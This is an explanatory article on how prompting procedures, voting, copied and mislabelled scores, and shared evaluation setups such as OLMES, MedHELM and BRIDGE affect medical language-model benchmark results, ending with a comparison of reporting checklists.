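| Chain-of-thought, vote among 11 | 83.7% | 74.0% | 93.4% |
| Ensemble refinement | 85.4% | 75.0% | 92.3% |
| Score in the "best" column | 86.5% | 81.8% | 95.2% |

The most elaborate of the three procedures scored highest on MedQA and lowest on professional medicine. The 81.8% on PubMedQA came from a further search for prompts, followed by a vote among 11 answers. The search used separate development questions, which is sound practice. But the "best" column combines scores from different procedures and even different versions of the model, so a user could obtain all of them only by knowing which benchmark each question came from.

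### Medprompt

In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, introduced Medprompt, a procedure that took GPT-4 above 90% on MedQA without changing the model. It starts by preparing a pool of solved examples:

1. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer for each of the benchmark's training questions.
2. The software discards every question that GPT-4 got wrong, on the assumption that its reasoning there can't be trusted.
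3. An embedding model turns each remaining question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

For each test question, the procedure continues as follows:

1. The software finds the five training questions whose embeddings are most similar to that of the test question.
2. It puts them in the prompt, with GPT-4's reasoning and answers.
3. It shuffles the options of the test question, and GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer.
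4. It repeats the shuffle and the answer until it has five answers, and takes the most frequent one.

Shuffling the options matters because GPT-4 is slightly more likely to choose options in certain positions. An answer chosen only because it comes first will lose votes when the order changes.

Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* reports how GPT-4's MedQA score rose as the team added each part of the procedure. The score was 81.7% zero-shot, 83.9% with random examples, 87.3% when the examples included chains of thought, 88.4% when they were also similar to the question, and 90.2% with the shuffled vote, a total gain of 8.5 points. With 20 examples and 11 votes, the score reached 90.6%.

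To avoid fitting the procedure to the test questions, the team set aside a random 20% of each dataset until the end. Average accuracy was 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest, which is good evidence that the gain from Medprompt did not come from a lucky choice of prompt.

The result is weaker evidence that GPT-4 was a better medical model than Med-PaLM 2, because nobody reported Med-PaLM 2's score with Medprompt. It does show that a general model with five calls per question could beat a specialised one whose developers had used up to 44 calls.

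### A table with eight procedures

In *AutoMedPrompt*, Wu, Koo and colleagues (2025) compared a new prompting method with many of these results. The method uses one language model to criticise another's answers and rewrite its general instructions, and keeps the new instructions only if accuracy rises on 50 validation questions. They applied it to Llama 3 70B, an open, general-purpose model.

Their table also includes two open alternatives to the proprietary systems. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) presents a medical model derived from Llama 2. In *OpenMedLM*, Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues (2024) applied a procedure similar to Medprompt to the general model Yi 34B. The third benchmark, NephSAP, has 858 questions from a self-assessment programme for kidney specialists. Wu and colleagues used 500 of them for testing.

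The paper doesn't give the source of each score in the upper rows or the number of examples in the prompt. The sources below are those with matching scores.

| Row | PubMedQA / MedQA / NephSAP (%) | Shots and strategy | Source | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-base | 80.4 / 81.7 / 63.6 | PubMedQA: listed as five-shot. MedQA: zero-shot, but from a released GPT-4 | Singhal and colleagues; Microsoft | Source, model version and prompt for NephSAP |
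| Claude 3 Opus | 74.9 / 64.7 / 40.8 | Not stated | Not stated | The whole procedure |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 81.8 / 85.4 / none | PubMedQA: vote among 11. MedQA: ensemble refinement | Singhal and colleagues | Little |
| MEDITRON 70B | 80.0 / 65.4 / 29.8 | First two: no examples, one answer, after fine-tuning on each benchmark | *MEDITRON-70B*; NephSAP apparently measured by Wu and colleagues | Prompt for NephSAP |
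| GPT-4 (Medprompt) | 82.0 / 90.2 / none | Five similar examples, vote among five | Nori and colleagues | Little |
| OpenMedLM | 77.3 / 72.6 / none | Five similar examples with chain-of-thought, vote | Maharjan and colleagues | The row omits the model's name, Yi 34B |
| Llama 3, zero-shot | 71.6 / 75.2 / 61.6 | No examples | Own test | Temperature |
| Llama 3, few-shot | 76.0 / 75.4 / 58.8 | Random examples | Own test | Temperature and number of examples |
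| Llama 3, chain-of-thought | 71.4 / 76.4 / 48.0 | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning template | Own test | Temperature |
| Llama 3, AutoMedPrompt | 82.6 / 77.7 / 63.8 | Optimised instructions | Own test | Temperature |

Some rows combine results from different procedures or models. The first row probably does, because it gives 81.7% for MedQA, while GPT-4-base scored 86.1% on the four-option version with five examples. The MEDITRON row covers at least two models, since its developers fine-tuned one copy on PubMedQA and another on MedQA. They reported 81.6% and 70.2% with a vote among five chains of thought, so this row shows MEDITRON without a vote, while the rows for Med-PaLM 2, Medprompt and OpenMedLM include one.

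Wu and colleagues report a record score of 82.6% on PubMedQA, compared with 82.0% for Medprompt. That is a lead of three questions out of 500, and each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. They also report that AutoMedPrompt surpassed GPT-4 on NephSAP by 63.8% to 63.6%, a difference of one question. In an earlier study by the same group, *A Comparative Study of Open-Source Large Language Models, GPT-4 and Claude 2* (2023), GPT-4 scored 73.3% on all 858 NephSAP questions. The different selection of questions is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 10 points, so the model or the procedure probably changed as well.

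The bottom four rows, which come from the same model and research team, support a more modest conclusion. On PubMedQA, the optimised instructions raised Llama 3's score by 11 points over its zero-shot result. That is 55 more correct answers out of 500, which chance can't plausibly explain. The gains on MedQA and NephSAP were only 2.5 and 2.2 points.

### How do copied scores lose their settings?

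Researchers often have to copy results from other papers because they can't run the models themselves. Wu and colleagues say they had no permission to use Med-PaLM 2 and couldn't afford to run Medprompt and OpenMedLM on NephSAP. The MEDITRON team also took its figures for GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 from other papers. It reported that MEDITRON scored 0.2 points below Med-PaLM 2 on PubMedQA, a difference of one question. But the team had fine-tuned MEDITRON on 200,000 automatically generated PubMedQA questions, while Google had fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 without any questions from that dataset.

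A copied score can also pick up a wrong label. In Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, the 60.2% on MedQA came from few-shot and voting methods. *Towards Evaluating and Building Versatile Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024) describes its multiple-choice comparison as zero-shot, but its MEDITRON row matches scores that the 7-billion-parameter version reached after fine-tuning on each benchmark. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, put a five-shot result from the first GPT-4 in a column headed GPT-4-Turbo, although a note under the table gives its true origin. The table lists these and two similar cases:

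| Score | What the original authors measured | What a later paper calls it |
|---|---|---|
| 60.2% on MedQA | Codex, vote among 100 chains of thought | GPT-3.5, with no procedure (Singhal and colleagues) |
| 75.2% on PubMedQA | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, five-shot (Singhal and colleagues; Nori and colleagues) |
| 81.4% on MedQA | First GPT-4, five-shot | GPT-4-Turbo, five-shot (Nori and colleagues) |
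| 70.2% on MedQA | Fine-tuned MEDITRON-70B, vote among five, no examples | Random few-shot (Maharjan and colleagues) |
| 74.4% on PubMedQA | MEDITRON-7B, fine-tuned on PubMedQA | Zero-shot (*Towards Evaluating and Building Versatile Large Language Models for Medicine*) |

Some of these errors are small. GPT-4's actual five-shot score on PubMedQA was 74.4%, so the wrong label changed the comparison by less than a point. The mistake in the Medprompt paper is still surprising, because all five researchers who measured the score for the first GPT-4 study also worked on that paper.

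Other errors change what a reader would expect from the model. A reader who saw MEDITRON-7B's 74.4% on PubMedQA labelled "zero-shot" would expect the model to work without examples or fine-tuning. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), it scored 2.0% without fine-tuning on PubMedQA, because 99% of its outputs contained no readable answer. Its developers had measured 69.3% with three examples.

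Some authors disclose such problems in notes, which help only if they are kept with the scores. *M-QALM* (2024) explains in a footnote that its "zero-shot" multiple-choice scores came from prompts with one example, which helped models keep to the format. *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval* (2024) marks scores that depend on ensemble refinement or on a custom voting method from OpenAI. The Medprompt paper labels the Med-PaLM scores "choose best" and explains that Google had picked the best strategy for each dataset.

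### What happened when researchers retested medical models?

Most of a model's lead can come from fine-tuning it but not its competitors. *MEDITRON-70B* reports an average of 69.0% over five benchmark columns for its model and 57.4% for Clinical Camel, another medical model based on Llama 2, which the team did not fine-tune further. The general model Llama-2-70B averaged 67.2% after the same fine-tuning as MEDITRON. It therefore beat Clinical Camel by 9.8 points without extra medical pretraining, compared with MEDITRON's 11.6 points.

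In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) removed such differences by comparing each medical model with the general model it was adapted from. They tested ten medical language models on 22 text datasets, eight of them based on clinical notes, and two medical vision-language models on eight image datasets.

For the three-shot tests, the researchers generated ten prompt formats, added a default one, and combined each of these 11 formats with ten sets of examples. They tried the 110 combinations on up to 500 validation questions and chose the best one for each model separately. In the zero-shot tests, they chose only the format. If a model's developers had recommended a format, the researchers kept it.

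They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy. A medical model won if the whole interval was above zero, lost if the whole interval was below zero, and tied otherwise.

| Tests | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, zero-shot | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three-shot | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
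| Clinical notes, zero-shot | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three-shot | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Images, zero-shot | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Images, three-shot | 6.3% | 81.3% | 12.5% |

Only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost on medical knowledge in both settings. The Med42 models are missing from the medical knowledge rows because their developers had trained them on those benchmarks.

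Jeong and colleagues also tried a less careful comparison, in which they chose the prompt only for the medical model, gave the same prompt to the general model and counted any higher score as a win. The medical models' zero-shot win rate on medical knowledge rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. The choice of prompt alone could reverse a result. Clinical Camel won none of its three-shot comparisons when each model had its own prompt, but 54.5% when both used the prompt chosen for Clinical Camel. On one test, the formats chosen for the two models differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

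The medical models' losses were partly due to formatting. When Jeong and colleagues forced every model to choose a valid answer letter, the zero-shot loss rate on medical knowledge fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and the win rate rose to 16.9%. MEDITRON-70B went from no wins to winning 30.8% of its comparisons. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), the first version of the study, had found small improvements for four of seven medical language models under the same rule. The evidence that medical training rarely helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

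A tie also doesn't prove that two models are equally good. Nine of the 13 medical knowledge tests are single MMLU subjects. Several of these have fewer than 300 questions, and a real difference of 3 points would usually go undetected on a test of that size.

The developers' case is strongest for users who plan to fine-tune. After Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair, the medical models won 53.8% of the comparisons on medical knowledge, lost none, and gained 1.6 points on average. On clinical notes they won 6.7%, tied 90.7% and lost 2.7%. The benefits also seem uneven in the MEDITRON team's own five-shot comparison before fine-tuning, where MEDITRON-70B beat Llama-2-70B by 7.0 points on PubMedQA but only 1.4 on four-option MedQA.

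### MedQA near its ceiling

By late 2026, MedQA could no longer separate the strongest models well. OpenAI's o1-preview had already scored 96.0% in 2024, and Nori and colleagues described the model as close to saturating many medical benchmarks. In *HealMed*, scores on the English questions reach 98.67%, or 74 of 75 correct. One answer changes the score by 1.3 points.

Weaker models still differ in their MedQA scores. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports zero-shot results for 56 models over several runs. In the fourth run, the highest score in any column of the table was 87.2% for the medical model MedGemma-27B and 73.0% for OpenBioLLM-70B.

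A new model can beat a score of 96.0% by at most 4 points. On the full test of 1,273 questions, a model that scores 96.0% gets about 51 wrong, and one that scores 97.0% gets about 38 wrong. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so sampling error alone could explain the 1-point gap.

Differences in procedure also have less effect when scores are near 100%, because fewer wrong answers remain to correct, but the effect can still be as large as the gap between models. If 1% of a model's answers on MedQA are unreadable, the rule for scoring them affects about 13 questions, enough to move the score from 96% to 97%. Nori and colleagues ran o1-preview three times with each prompt and found that including five examples lowered its MedQA score significantly, while taking a vote among several answers raised its scores on every benchmark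 they tried. Effects of this size can decide which of two models above 95% ranks higher, though they could not have changed the ranking when Flan-PaLM led by 17 points.

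## Does testing every model in one shared setup solve the problem?

Testing every model in one shared setup, with the same prompts, settings and scoring code, removes most accidental differences between scores. The comparison still isn't neutral, because any given prompt suits some models better than others. A shared setup also doesn't help with models that the evaluators can't run.

Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) noted in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* that papers differed in their tasks, prompts and scoring methods. They used one set of evaluation code for their small experiments and another for their final results, and warned readers not to compare results between the two.

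### What OLMES fixes

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, collected published scores for the same models on ARC Challenge, the set of school science questions. These are the scores for two of the models:

| Source of the score | Solved examples | Format | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | Cloze | 49.4% | None |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | 59.4% | 60.2% |
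| Llama 3 model card | 25 | Lettered options | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| OLMES | 5 | Lettered options | 67.3% | 79.3% |

Llama-3-8B leads Llama-2-13B by 0.8 points on the leaderboard and by 11 points on the model card. But a reader who compared Llama-2-13B's model card score with Llama-3-8B's leaderboard score would conclude that the older model leads by 7.4 points, even though the label "25-shot" would be correct for both scores.

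OLMES is a standard procedure for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. An evaluator who follows it tests each model in five steps:

1. Take the test questions, or the validation questions if the test answers are not public. If there are more than 1,500, draw 1,000 of them with a fixed random seed.
2. Put each question into the exact template for that benchmark.
3. Add the same five solved examples, which Gu and colleagues chose by hand so that the correct answers are spread across the letters.
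4. Run the benchmark in both formats, cloze and lettered options.
5. Report the higher of the two scores.

The template even specifies a space before each option letter, because most models represent a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as two different tokens. Without the space, the letter in the list of options would be a different token from the one the model has to produce as its answer.

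The cloze format also needs a rule for comparing answers of different lengths and familiarity. For three benchmarks, OLMES subtracts the log-probability that the answer $y$ would have without the question:

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid u)$$

Here $x$ is the full prompt and $u$ is only the word "Answer:". A model may give "whirlpool bath" a low probability just because the phrase is rarer than "bathtub", and the subtraction corrects for this. For five other benchmarks, OLMES divides the log-probability by the answer's length in characters, and for two it makes no correction. Gu and colleagues tested these choices on 15 models and found that choosing the best rule separately for each model would have raised scores by an average of at most 1.1 points.

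Step 5 reports only the better of two results, but chance inflates that result only slightly. On the 1,172 questions of ARC Challenge, a score of 67% has a standard error of 1.4 points. If a model were equally good in both formats, the higher score would exceed its true accuracy by at most about 0.8 points on average. The two scores are often much further apart than that. Llama-3-70B scored 93.7% with lettered options and 69.0% with the cloze format, while the eight weakest models scored close to chance with lettered options and clearly above it with the cloze format.

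The 2024 version of OLMES covers base models and multiple-choice questions. It has no rules for chain-of-thought prompts or for extracting an answer from generated text, so it doesn't address the output limits and extraction errors that affect current reasoning models.

### How a library records the setup

EleutherAI, a research group, maintains a public evaluation harness, a software library that runs many benchmarks on many models. Its developers, Biderman and colleagues, let users choose the benchmarks but supply a default procedure for each. A configuration file holds the prompt and the other task details. An evaluator can tell others how to repeat a test by publishing this file and the library's version number. The harness can also save every output, and it calculates a standard error by default.

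The shared setup's developers need a rule for choosing default prompts, since many benchmarks are older than the models now tested on them. They first look for a procedure that model developers agree on, then for an official implementation, and then for agreement among people who evaluate models. If none exists, they choose among the common versions. They put model developers first partly because many don't release their models in the form they tested, so others can match the published scores only by copying the procedure. This order makes new scores comparable with old ones, but it gives the most influence to the companies whose models are being compared.

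A library's name alone doesn't identify a setup. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison of three MMLU implementations in which both the scores and the ranking of the models differed widely. The two standards described here also differ in how they calculate the final MMLU score. OLMES averages within each of the 57 subjects before averaging across them, while Biderman and colleagues consider it correct to average over all questions.

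### Three medical setups

MedHELM, BRIDGE and Medmarks each test many models with shared prompts and scoring code. MedHELM (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) covers clinical work such as writing notes, answering patients' messages and assigning billing codes. BRIDGE (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Medmarks (Warner and colleagues) combines exam questions with calculations, note writing and simulated consultations.

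| | MedHELM | BRIDGE | Medmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 9 | 95 | 61, in 71 configurations |
| Tests | 35 benchmarks | 87 tasks | 30 benchmarks |
| Prompts | One template per benchmark | Zero-shot, chain-of-thought and five-shot versions of each task | One template per benchmark |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 for every model | Temperature 0, unless the developer's documentation specifies otherwise | The developer's recommended settings |
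| Runs | One score per model and benchmark | One per model, task and prompt version | Three on almost all multiple-choice benchmarks, two of them with shuffled options |
| Public material | Code, scores, and outputs for public datasets | Code, scores and the open datasets | Code, scores and datasets |

The model counts come from the papers, and the projects have since added models. *BRIDGE* (2025), a public leaderboard from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, listed 107 models by April 2026. It ranks them separately for each of the three prompt versions and labels Qwen3 models as "Thinking" or "Non-Thinking".

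Privacy limits what the projects can publish. The BRIDGE team keeps its models' outputs on hospital servers. Fourteen of MedHELM's 35 benchmarks are private, and seven more require permission. Readers can examine individual records only for the public datasets, according to Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), an article on the project's early results. Stanford CRFM's *MedHELM*, the project's online manual, gives commands for downloading the results and running the tests. For one task, writing database queries, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM EHRSQL* provides the results of 13 models on each of 1,000 questions. With such data, readers can correct for lucky top scores, which they can't do with only a table of averages.

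The BRIDGE leaderboard also accepts outputs that developers generate themselves on the open datasets. The team scores them against reference answers it hasn't published, so developers can't copy those answers. But one final output per question doesn't show whether the developer followed the shared setup or departed from it, for example by changing the temperature or taking a vote among many answers.

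Scoring can favour some models even when the rule is the same for all. On 13 of MedHELM's benchmarks, three language models rate each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the mean of the nine ratings. The graders, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, are also among the nine models being compared. If a grader rates answers that resemble its own higher, it raises its own score, though averaging with the other two graders reduces the effect. Bedi and colleagues checked the graders against clinicians on 56 answers. Agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly above the 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. With a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.69, this is weak evidence that the graders are as reliable as clinicians.

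MedHELM and Medmarks rank models by win rate, which raises another difficulty because a win rate depends on the other models in the table. In MedHELM, a model's win rate is the share of its benchmark-by-benchmark comparisons with other models in which it scores at least as high. DeepSeek-R1 won 66% of its comparisons with eight rivals. Adding a ninth that it beat on every benchmark would raise its win rate to about 70% with no change in its answers, so a win rate should not be copied into another table. Win rates also ignore the size of a win, so o3-mini came second with 64% despite having the highest average score, 0.77 compared with DeepSeek-R1's 0.75.

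Different shared setups can also lead to different conclusions. Warner and colleagues found that recent medical models in Medmarks usually beat the general models they were built on, while Wu and colleagues found that most medical models in BRIDGE did not. Much of this difference comes from the choice of models, because Medmarks leaves out older medical models. Both projects tested MedGemma-27B and the general model Gemma-3-27B. In Medmarks, MedGemma's win rate was 50.2% and Gemma's was 46.1%. In BRIDGE, their zero-shot scores were 40.8 and 39.9 out of 100, a difference that was not statistically significant.

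### Should every model get the same prompt?

Some evaluators want to give every model the same prompts, so that only the model varies. Others want to test each model as its developer recommends, because a fixed prompt favours the models it happens to suit.

Biderman and colleagues provide the strongest older evidence against using a single prompt. On ARC Challenge, switching from the cloze format to lettered options raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. On the easier version of the test, the same switch lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's score from 72.4% to 26.5%, about the level of guessing. Its outputs showed that it had failed to follow the format, but an evaluator who had tried only lettered options could have attributed the low score to a lack of school science knowledge.

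These were base models from 2022 and 2023, and the dispute about formats matters much less today. In the OLMES tests, the stronger models generally scored higher with lettered options on seven of the ten benchmarks and about the same in both formats on the other three. Chat models now routinely receive questions with lettered options. In Epoch AI's experiments with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, changes to the prompt and temperature had no significant effect, which fits this pattern.

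BRIDGE provides evidence that prompts still affect models unequally on other tasks. The scores below average several measures, including accuracy and overlap with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Zero-shot | Five-shot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.8 | 53.4 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 51.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 52.6 | 8.4 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 43.8 | 55.5 | 11.7 |
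| MedGemma-27B | 40.8 | 52.0 | 11.2 |
| MEDITRON-70B | 15.7 | 32.1 | 16.4 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.8 points either side of each score, so the first four models are hard to separate without examples, but Gemini-1.5-Pro clearly leads with five examples. DeepSeek-R1 is 3.4 points ahead of MedGemma-27B without examples and 0.6 points behind with them. Examples helped 91 of the 95 models, and they helped most on tasks such as finding drug names and doses in a note, where the model has to learn what counts as an answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only 11 models. Wu and colleagues used one random set of five examples per task, and the intervals don't cover the effect of choosing a different set.

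Medmarks shows a smaller effect in newer models. Warner and colleagues ran Grok 4 three times on M-ARC, a small medical reasoning test. Its best and worst scores were 11 points apart when they shuffled the answer options between runs, and 2 points apart when they kept the order fixed. For GPT-5.1, the gap was 5 points with shuffling and 3 without. Using one fixed order for a results table could therefore have raised or lowered Grok 4's score by several points, even though every model received the same text.

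Stanford HAI reports that in early MedHELM results, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Phi-3.5 often scored poorly because they declined to answer sensitive medical questions or wrote an explanation where the prompt asked for a letter. When every model gets the same prompt, both count as errors. A refusal is a real weakness, because a clinician would get no answer either. But an explanation that contains the right answer is a problem only for the scoring script, and a different prompt or script could fix it.

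Following each developer's recommendations can also make a comparison uneven, because the recommended settings can differ in cost. In Medmarks, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 ran with medium reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Pro with high effort and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, because those were the defaults. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest win rate on the tests with checkable answers (66.3%, compared with 62.6% for Claude), but it cost about ten times as much per question as the cheaper models. The comparison shows what a user gets from the defaults, but not which model would do better with equal effort. Raising the effort from medium to high improved gpt-oss-120B's win rate by about 1 point, so the defaults could explain part of the gap.

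A developer can also benefit from a fixed prompt by training for it. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match the format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, including the characters separating parts of the prompt. The models' scores then rose there without a matching improvement in what the models could do.

### Two conditions, several prompts or equal tuning

The simplest compromise is to report more than one condition, as BRIDGE does. Its three prompt versions required about 39.5 million outputs, three times as many as one version would have. Developers can still quote only the ranking in which their model does best, so a table that cites BRIDGE needs to name the prompt version.

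Another compromise is to test each task with several prompts. The eCream Project's *ECREAM-LLM Leaderboard* does this for medical tasks in six languages, to make the results depend less on any one wording. But an average can hide how much a model's score varies between prompts. Suppose model A scores 80% with each of three prompts, and model B scores 90%, 90% and 48%. A leads on average, 80% to 76%, but B is better with two of the three prompts. A hospital that builds a tool around one of those two prompts would do better with B, while A is safer if clinicians will type their own questions.

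The third option is to tune the prompt for every model with the same budget, on questions that don't count towards the score. Jeong and colleagues' comparison of medical and general models came close to this, and their results changed greatly when they tuned the prompt for only one model in each pair. Equal tuning best matches the situation of a hospital that will develop its own prompt before using a model. It also avoids the complaint that a fixed prompt is unfair, if the candidate prompts are varied enough to include a good one for each model.

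Tuning takes a lot of computation, though. Trying 110 combinations of format and examples on 500 questions takes 55,000 outputs per model, 43 times as many as one run through MedQA's test questions. A smaller search of ten prompts on 200 questions takes 2,000 outputs, but an accuracy of 85% on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.5 points. This smaller search will find a prompt that avoids a serious formatting failure, but will often miss one that is better by a point or two.

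A report also has to state how it defines an "equal budget". Two models that each try 50 prompts have had the same number of attempts, but a reasoning model may write ten times as much text in each. If the budget is a number of tokens, as Zhang and colleagues proposed, the reasoning model can try fewer prompts. Either definition can be reasonable. For a medical table, a sensible minimum is to test every model with one shared prompt, run a small prompt search of equal budget for each, and print both scores. If a model's two scores differ widely, readers can see that the shared prompt didn't suit it.

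### Models that nobody can retest

A shared setup can include only models that the evaluators can run. Biderman and colleagues point out that the developers of the first Llama model had to copy scores for PaLM and Chinchilla from other reports because outsiders had no access to either model. Even when evaluators can use a model through a hosted service, many services don't reveal token probabilities, so evaluators can't score those models with the cloze format.

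Medical data also limit which models can be tested, since hospitals can't send patient records to ordinary public services. Stanford's team chose its first six models partly because they were available on the university's secure systems. Wu and colleagues could not include Med-PaLM 2, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in BRIDGE because of limited access and resources. Either table may therefore be missing a stronger model than the one it ranks first.

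Open models avoid much of this trouble because an evaluator can keep a copy of the weights. A company can withdraw a hosted model at any time, and after that nobody can test it with a new prompt or on a new benchmark. Researchers can still rescore its saved outputs with a better extraction script.

Cost has a similar effect even while a model is available. Bedi and colleagues estimated that one update of MedHELM, with nine models and 35 benchmarks, would cost at most $11,739 at May 2025 prices, with about 62% of that paying for the three graders. *OpenMedEval*, a comparison of 172 open models on 93 datasets, gives the computation needed to rerun every model as one reason for not adding more languages. As a leaderboard grows, its owners have a stronger reason to test only new models and keep the old scores, which may come from earlier versions of the setup.

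A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Reporting the model's dated version reduces the risk of confusing one version with another. MedHELM used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and BRIDGE used the August 2024 version, so a table that lists only "GPT-4o" could refer to either. MedHELM gives no date for DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Evaluators can look for unannounced changes to a model by repeating old questions. Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions a few months later, and 30 answers have changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, so the score has fallen by 1 point. If nothing had changed in the model, the standard error of that difference would be about $\sqrt{30 + 20}/1000 \approx 0.007$, or 0.7 points, so the fall could be chance. With 60 answers lost and 20 gained, the fall would be 4 points with a standard error of 0.9, which chance can't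 plausibly explain. Even then, the cause might be a fault at the hosting company rather than a new version of the model. The evaluator can mark the old score as out of date, but can't test the earlier version again.

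## What do reporting guidelines ask for, and do medical studies follow them?

When nobody can rerun a model, readers depend on what the evaluators recorded. Several groups have written guidelines on what to report. The medical checklists discussed below cover generation settings well, the number of attempts unevenly, and the marking of copied scores not at all. Auditors have found that most medical studies leave out both the settings and the number of attempts. But most of the studies they examined came out too early to have used a guideline, so there is little evidence on whether guidelines change practice.

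### Three medical checklists

TRIPOD is a family of reporting guidelines for studies that predict a diagnosis or a patient's outcome. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extended it to language models. TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items split into 50 subitems, 32 of which apply to every study.

Item 6c covers how the authors generated text, including "inference settings (e.g., seed, temperature, max token length, penalties), as relevant". It also mentions the consistency of outputs, but no item calls for the number of attempts. Authors explain how they designed and selected their prompts under item 9a, and how they compared the model with other models under item 7e. "We compared our result with published scores" would be enough for 7e, although it doesn't tell readers how those scores were produced.

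Item 6c also doesn't apply to every study. Gallifant and colleagues sort studies into four research designs and assign the item to three: new methods, newly developed models and evaluations of existing models. The fourth is the evaluation of a model in clinical use. The designs overlap, so many clinical studies will still fall under 6c, but a hospital trial that fits only the fourth design could comply without reporting the temperature.

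MI-CLEAR-LLM is a shorter checklist for studies of how accurate language models are in healthcare. The first version, from September 2024, was mainly for tests through chat websites such as ChatGPT. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, extended it to models that researchers query with their own software or run on their own computers. One of its eight categories deals with randomness and has four parts:

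- the temperature and any similar settings
- the number of times the researchers queried the model
- the rule for combining several responses, and the reason for choosing it
- an analysis of how consistent the responses were

The checklist's examples of a combining rule are a majority vote, an average score and "at least one correct answer across attempts". In the earlier two-option example, one model scored 68%, 60% and 99% respectively under these rules, so reporting the rule can by itself prevent a serious misreading.

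Park and colleagues also want authors to summarise how they developed the prompt, including the number of rounds and the intermediate versions, and they encourage authors to report prompts that failed. A reader who knows that a team tried 40 wordings can allow for some luck in the best one's results. Even small changes in wording can matter. In a radiology study that Park and colleagues cite, replacing "Calculate" with "Determine" in the request for a liver imaging category changed the outputs substantially.

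Another entry covers whether the researchers asked their questions in one conversation or separately. In one conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the input for the next question, so the score can depend on the order of the questions. Sending each question as an independent request avoids this.

The newest of the three is *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, which Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) developed by international consensus. It covers images as well as text, and its list of generation settings is the most detailed: temperature, top-k, top-p, output limit, repetition penalties and seed. Other items cover the number of prompt attempts, how the authors selected the final output, and the results of repeated generations. One of its examples of selection is a radiologist picking the best response. This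 would inflate a score much as any-of-k scoring does, and readers wouldn't know unless the authors mentioned it.

REFINE also defines testing as a final evaluation that researchers perform once, on unseen data, without using the results to change the design. Authors who followed this definition could not report the best of five runs as their test result. But the definition is part of the terminology, and no item requires authors to state that they tested only once. The phrase "prompt attempts" is ambiguous because it could mean repeating one prompt or trying several wordings.

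### Rules from outside medicine

Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, propose a ten-field form for systems that combine a language model with other steps, such as document search. Authors enter the prompts, decoding parameters, aggregation method and "randomness controls" (the seeds, sampling strategy and number of runs).

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) proposes seven rules for developers' reports on new models. Under Rule 3, developers should use one setup to rerun the models they compare against, and should say which scores they copied. This is the only rule in any of these guidelines that deals directly with copied scores.

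Under Rule 2, developers should report more than one run or state that there was only one. In Türkoğlu's explanation, a run means a training run, repeated to see how much the result varies. A developer who trained a model once, tested it on MedQA ten times and published the highest score could satisfy the rule by stating that the model was trained only once.

| Guideline | Generation settings | Number of runs or attempts | Copied scores | Zero-shot and few-shot |
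|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Seed, temperature, output limit, penalties | Consistency of outputs, but no count | How the authors compared models, in general terms | Prompt design, in general terms |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM, 2025 version | Temperature and similar settings | Number of attempts, combining rule, consistency | Nothing | Few-shot prompting named as a strategy to report |
| REFINE | The fullest list | Number of attempts, selection of output, results of repeats | Nothing | Strategy used, and how different strategies affected performance |
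| ReproEvalCard | Decoding parameters, seeds | Number of runs | Nothing | Prompt templates |
| Türkoğlu's rules | Nothing specific | Training runs | Rerun the models, and mark copied scores | One setup for all rerun models |

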